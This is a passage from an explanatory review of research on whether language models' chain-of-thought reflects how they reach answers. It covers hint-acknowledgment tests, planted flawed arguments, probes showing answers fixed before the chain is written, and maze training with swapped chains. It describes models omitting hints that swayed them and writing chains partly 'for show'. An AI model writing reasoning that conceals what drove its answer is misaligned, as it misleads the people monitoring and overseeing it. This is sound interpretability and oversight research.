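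In practice, the error's location has to come from a checker that makes mistakes. Tyen and colleagues simulated checkers of varying accuracy and found that, for most tasks, gains exceeded losses once the checker gave the right location about 60–70% of the time. GPT-4 reached 52.9% at best in 2023, but o3 averaged 83.7% on the same chains. Locating errors is therefore no longer an obvious obstacle to repairing short chains like these. However, the 60–70% threshold comes from PaLM 2's errors, and the errors that a stronger model still makes may be harder to repair.

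## Whether the written chain shows how the answer was reached

Finding and repairing a bad step is worthwhile only if the answer depends on the written steps, and it may not. A model might reach its answer another way and write a chain that played no part in producing it. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that chains often diverge from a model's real decision process and that many researchers assume otherwise. Of 42 papers on medical AI, 16 treated chains as a way to make a model interpretable.

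This objection doesn't affect every use of step grading. A mathematician who needs a proof can use any valid one, wherever it came from. But someone who reads a sound chain on one puzzle and expects the model to solve the next is assuming the chain is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer.

A chain can be valid or faithful without being both. If a model copies the Ana-Ben-Cal table from a stray line in the prompt and then adds the careful seven-line chain, the chain is valid but not faithful. If a model writes "Ana is not from Rome, so she is from Oslo", and correcting that sentence makes it change its table, the bad inference shaped the answer, so the chain is faithful despite being invalid.

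### Hints that the chain leaves out

One way to look for unfaithful chains is to put a hint in the question and check whether the chain mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions from two exam-style benchmarks, MMLU and the harder GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young then examined the 10,276 cases in which one of the five written hints made a model switch to that option. (The sixth hint only reordered the options.)

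Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each chain acknowledged relying on the hint, and it classified 69.7% as doing so. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models tested. Young also used a second method, which counted any chain containing keywords such as "professor" as an acknowledgment and sent the rest to three other models to judge.

| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
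|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The result in the professor row depends heavily on the definition, because nearly every chain mentioned the professor, but many then argued for the option as if the professor's opinion had made no difference. The ranking of models also depends on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 by the second method and seventh according to Claude.

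Published estimates of how often DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges hints range from 39% to 95%. The 39% comes from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found 59% for R1, and Young's two methods give 75% and 95%. The studies worded their hints differently, and the choice of judge also affects the rate. For *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026), Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had two Claude models judge the same R1 chains. The older model judged far fewer of them faithful, and its figure was close to Anthropic's.

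Comparisons within a single study are therefore safer to rely on than absolute rates. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for its non-reasoning model, so reasoning models seem to describe such influences more often.

The Redwood study also compared correct and incorrect hints across 30 models. All 30 were more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was incorrect, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because a model may solve a question on its second attempt without needing the hint. Excluding questions that a model sometimes got right unaided reduced the median gap to 19 points. A correct hint probably makes it easier to write a sound derivation of the answer. If so, some of the chains that a step grader would rate most highly also omit the hint that prompted the answer.

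*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because the model's computation is so parallel that any account of it in words has to leave something out. The objection seems fair when the hint was one influence among several. It is less convincing when the model would have given a different answer without the hint and the chain presents a full argument that never mentions it. A hint test can only detect the omission of something the researchers planted, so it can't show that an ordinary chain is faithful.

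### Changing the chain and watching the answer

Another approach is to alter the chain and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut chains short, added mistakes and paraphrased them, and found that the effect on the answer varied a lot between tasks. PaLM 2's backtracking results also suggest that some of its answers depended on the faulty text, since rewriting a chain from its first error worked better than rewriting it from a random step.

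*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) is a test of this kind with 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code, logic and law. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a particular wrong answer. The researchers placed this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning and let the model continue. They scored only cases where the argument contradicted what the model had concluded without it.

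Suppose a model normally puts Cal in Oslo, and its reasoning now opens with a bad argument for Ana. To count as faithful, the model has to meet three conditions:

- Its original reasoning and answer agree with each other.
- Its new reasoning and answer also agree, and if it departs from the planted argument, it identifies what was wrong.
- The planted argument changes the conclusion of its reasoning or its final answer.

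A model passes if it continues from the bad argument and answers "Ana", because its answer follows from the text even though the text is wrong. It fails if it accepts the argument for Ana and then answers "Cal" without explanation, which Han and colleagues call a silent correction.

Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the scored cases were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B was the most faithful at 73.3%, and Magistral-Small the least at 26.1%. Faithfulness averaged 24.2% on code, 28.1% on mathematics, 58.3% on logic and 70.2% on legal questions. Accuracy had almost no correlation with faithfulness (0.09, not distinguishable from zero) once the researchers accounted for differences between models and tasks.

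A model that writes "that argument ignores Ana's tea", explains the flaw and returns to Cal still fails the third condition under the published formula, because it has changed neither its conclusion nor its answer. This may partly explain the low scores in mathematics and code, where a competent model has good reason to reject a bad argument. But Han and colleagues report that most failures involved the second condition, so the main problem was a mismatch within the text.

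Reinforcement learning appears to make such mismatches more common. In two model families, versions trained on worked examples scored 60.1% and 61.4%, and adding reinforcement learning lowered the scores to 46.3% and 50.9%. Han and colleagues suggest that the model is rewarded for the format and the final answer, but not for keeping the two parts consistent. Better error correction could also lower the score, because of the third condition.

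### Why recovering from an error is ambiguous

Besides rerunning BIG-Bench Mistake, von Recum and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models by interfering with their own correct chains. The problems covered mathematics, science and logic, and every model had already solved all of them. At five points in each chain, from 10% to 90% of the way through, the researchers made one of seven changes:

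- add a correct step written by another model
- paraphrase everything so far
- insert random characters
- insert an unrelated passage from Wikipedia
- add a wrong step
- add a made-up mathematical fact
- insert the opening of a chain about another topic

The model then continued eight times from each altered chain, and von Recum and colleagues counted the model as robust if most of the continuations reached the right answer. By this measure, the models nearly always recovered, although the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did noticeably worse. But some of the planted errors may not have been errors. One problem concerns a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times its original value when a 5 is put in front of it. The paper's example of a "wrong" continuation states this same condition, so it contains no error.

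When a model reaches the right answer despite an error in its chain, it may have corrected the error, in which case the chain matters, or it may have been going to give that answer whatever the chain contained. The final answer is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

The text after the change offers some evidence that models correct for it rather than ignore it. Normally about 15% of sentences in these chains express doubt. The share rose sharply after most changes, with remarks such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and returned to normal within about five sentences. Chains also grew longer, typically by 10% to 20% after a wrong step and by more than 50% after a Wikipedia passage.

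In an experiment where one model took over another's chain, the text already written had a limited effect. QwQ-32B recovered 97.1% of the time from chains begun by the smallest model. The smallest model recovered 67.1% of the time from chains begun by QwQ-32B and 65.3% from its own, so a better opening barely helped it. However, these chains were only 30% complete, so most of the reasoning was still to be done.

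Paraphrasing did more harm than any other change, even though it kept the content. The paraphrased chains contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style and made more mistakes. Seven of the nine models also wrote shorter chains. So the text affects the answer partly through its tone. A grader who checks only the logical content of each step would give the original and the paraphrase the same score.

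### How early the answer is available

If a model already has its answer near the start of a chain, the rest of the chain can't be how it reached that answer. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut chains off at various points and tried to recover the answer by either making the model answer immediately or letting it continue freely eight times. With 10% of the chain written, Qwen3-32B answered 34% of competition mathematics problems correctly when it had to answer immediately. When it could continue, at least six of the eight continuations were correct on 70% of the problems. Across several models and tests, Wang and Zhu conclude that 52% to 88% of the tokens come after the answer is recoverable.

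Free continuation is weak evidence for their claim that models know the answer before they can say it, because it lets the model go on reasoning. Qwen3-32B solves 82% of these problems from scratch, so by the same standard it would "know" most of the answers before writing a word. One of their own examples is evidence against the claim. The problem defines f(x) = 2ˣ and asks for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))), which is 256. Forced to answer early, the model gave 4, which is f(f(1)). It seems to have been partway through the calculation and to have needed the remaining steps.

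In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity, and compared them with another model that read only the chain. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probes could predict the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b almost from the start of the chain, long before the other model could. On GPQA Diamond, which requires more reasoning, the probes started near chance and improved as the chain went on.

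To measure the mismatch, Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe and the reader improved over a chain. A difference of zero means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The two benchmarks differed less for gpt-oss-120b, at 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its chains on hard questions may also be for show.

They also found that remarks such as "aha" and "wait" appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe showed a large shift in the predicted answer, which suggests that the remarks often reflect real uncertainty. But the remarks did not reliably come at the same point as the shifts, so a reader can't assume that each one marks the moment when the model changed its answer.

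### Right paths from invalid searches

Evidence against reading chains literally comes from an experiment with mazes. For *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each maze came with a correct path and a chain recording how A-star, a standard route-finding algorithm, had searched for it. Because the chains follow a strict format, a program can replay every operation and reject any chain with an invalid step, such as a move through a wall.

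The researchers also trained models on swapped chains, which paired each maze and its correct path with the search record of a different maze. They then trained both kinds of model further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths.

| Mazes and training chains | Solved | Solved mazes with a valid chain | Solved after reinforcement learning | Solved mazes with a valid chain, after reinforcement learning |
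|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops, correct chains | 79.9% | 97.1% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| Without loops, swapped chains | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Randomly placed walls, correct chains | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Randomly placed walls, swapped chains | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

Even models trained only on correct chains sometimes wrote an invalid search followed by a correct path, and did so more often on harder mazes. In a separate experiment, only about half of the correct paths on the hardest mazes followed a valid chain. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on both kinds of maze, but on mazes with randomly placed walls it roughly halved the share of correct paths that followed valid chains.

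Models trained on the swapped chains did at least as well as those trained on correct ones, even though the swapped chains described the wrong maze. The swapped chains still helped, since a model trained on loop-free mazes with no chains solved only 10%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern in the training text matters more than what the text means. When they mixed correct and swapped chains, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the swapped chains became the majority.

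This shows that a model can benefit from writing a chain unrelated to the problem, but not that ordinary reasoning models work this way. Training on swapped chains teaches a model to disregard the chain's content, and nobody deliberately trains commercial models like that. The validity test is also strict, since a chain of thousands of tokens fails if it contains one illegal operation.

In the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues draw the much broader conclusion that people should not read intermediate text as reasoning at all. They argue that the text may simply be an addition to the prompt that makes a right answer more likely, and that any resemblance to human thought may be accidental. They also cite a study in which showing people a chain made them more willing to accept the answer, right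 or wrong. They recommend checking the solution itself, ideally with a separate program. This is easy for a finished logic grid but helps much less with a proof, where the steps are the solution.

### When a problem needs the written steps

The opposing argument starts from the limit on how much a model can compute in a single pass. Some problems need more successive steps as they get larger, so Nwadike and colleagues conclude that a model has to write down intermediate results to solve them in general. They accept that chains can be unfaithful, but see this as a problem to measure and reduce, not a reason to stop evaluating steps.

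This argument establishes that the written tokens must carry information, but not that they mean what they appear to mean in English. The evaluation organisation METR tested whether they do in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave three models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, each with a clue to the answer, so a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others had to be worked out, such as an email exchange revealing that the answer is four more than the solution to a brainteaser.

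METR examined 21,272 chains in which the model could not have worked out the clue without writing out its reasoning. It found only three where the model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue, and even those may have been mislabelled. This standard is lenient, since a chain in which the model attributes the numbers to a dream still passes if it contains the arithmetic. When METR required models to admit to using the clue, they were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. But the lenient standard is the relevant one for grading steps, because it tests whether the chain contains the calculation that produced the answer.

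METR needed an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues consistently, and this may have led them to write more about the clues. The result still fits well with the finding that chains track a model's internal state on hard questions and lag behind it on easy ones. It is also compatible with the maze results, which show that training can break the connection between a chain's content and the answer.

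For logic puzzles, this suggests that a chain is better evidence about a large grid than a small one. A strong model might solve the three-person puzzle without writing anything, in which case the seven-line chain would reveal little about how it did so. The puzzle size at which a model needs to write out its working probably increases as models improve, since Boppana and colleagues found that probes could predict larger models' answers earlier in the chain.

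### Chains that outsiders cannot see

Most of this evidence comes from open models, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users the raw chains of their leading models. For the newer Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models, the Redwood study used only summaries of the chains. If a summary doesn't mention a hint, the model may have left it out of the chain, or it may have been lost in the summary.

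Young's results show that much of what appears in the chain can be missing from the text a user sees. A rough keyword search found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but there is little reason to explain where an answer came from when responding to a multiple-choice question.

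Tests that alter the chain are even harder to run on closed systems. Han and colleagues found that some of these systems check whether the reasoning has been edited, which prevents researchers from planting an argument in it. When they put the argument in the conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had said. Outsiders can still plant a hint in a closed model's prompt and see whether the answer changes, but only the developer can check whether the full chain mentions it.
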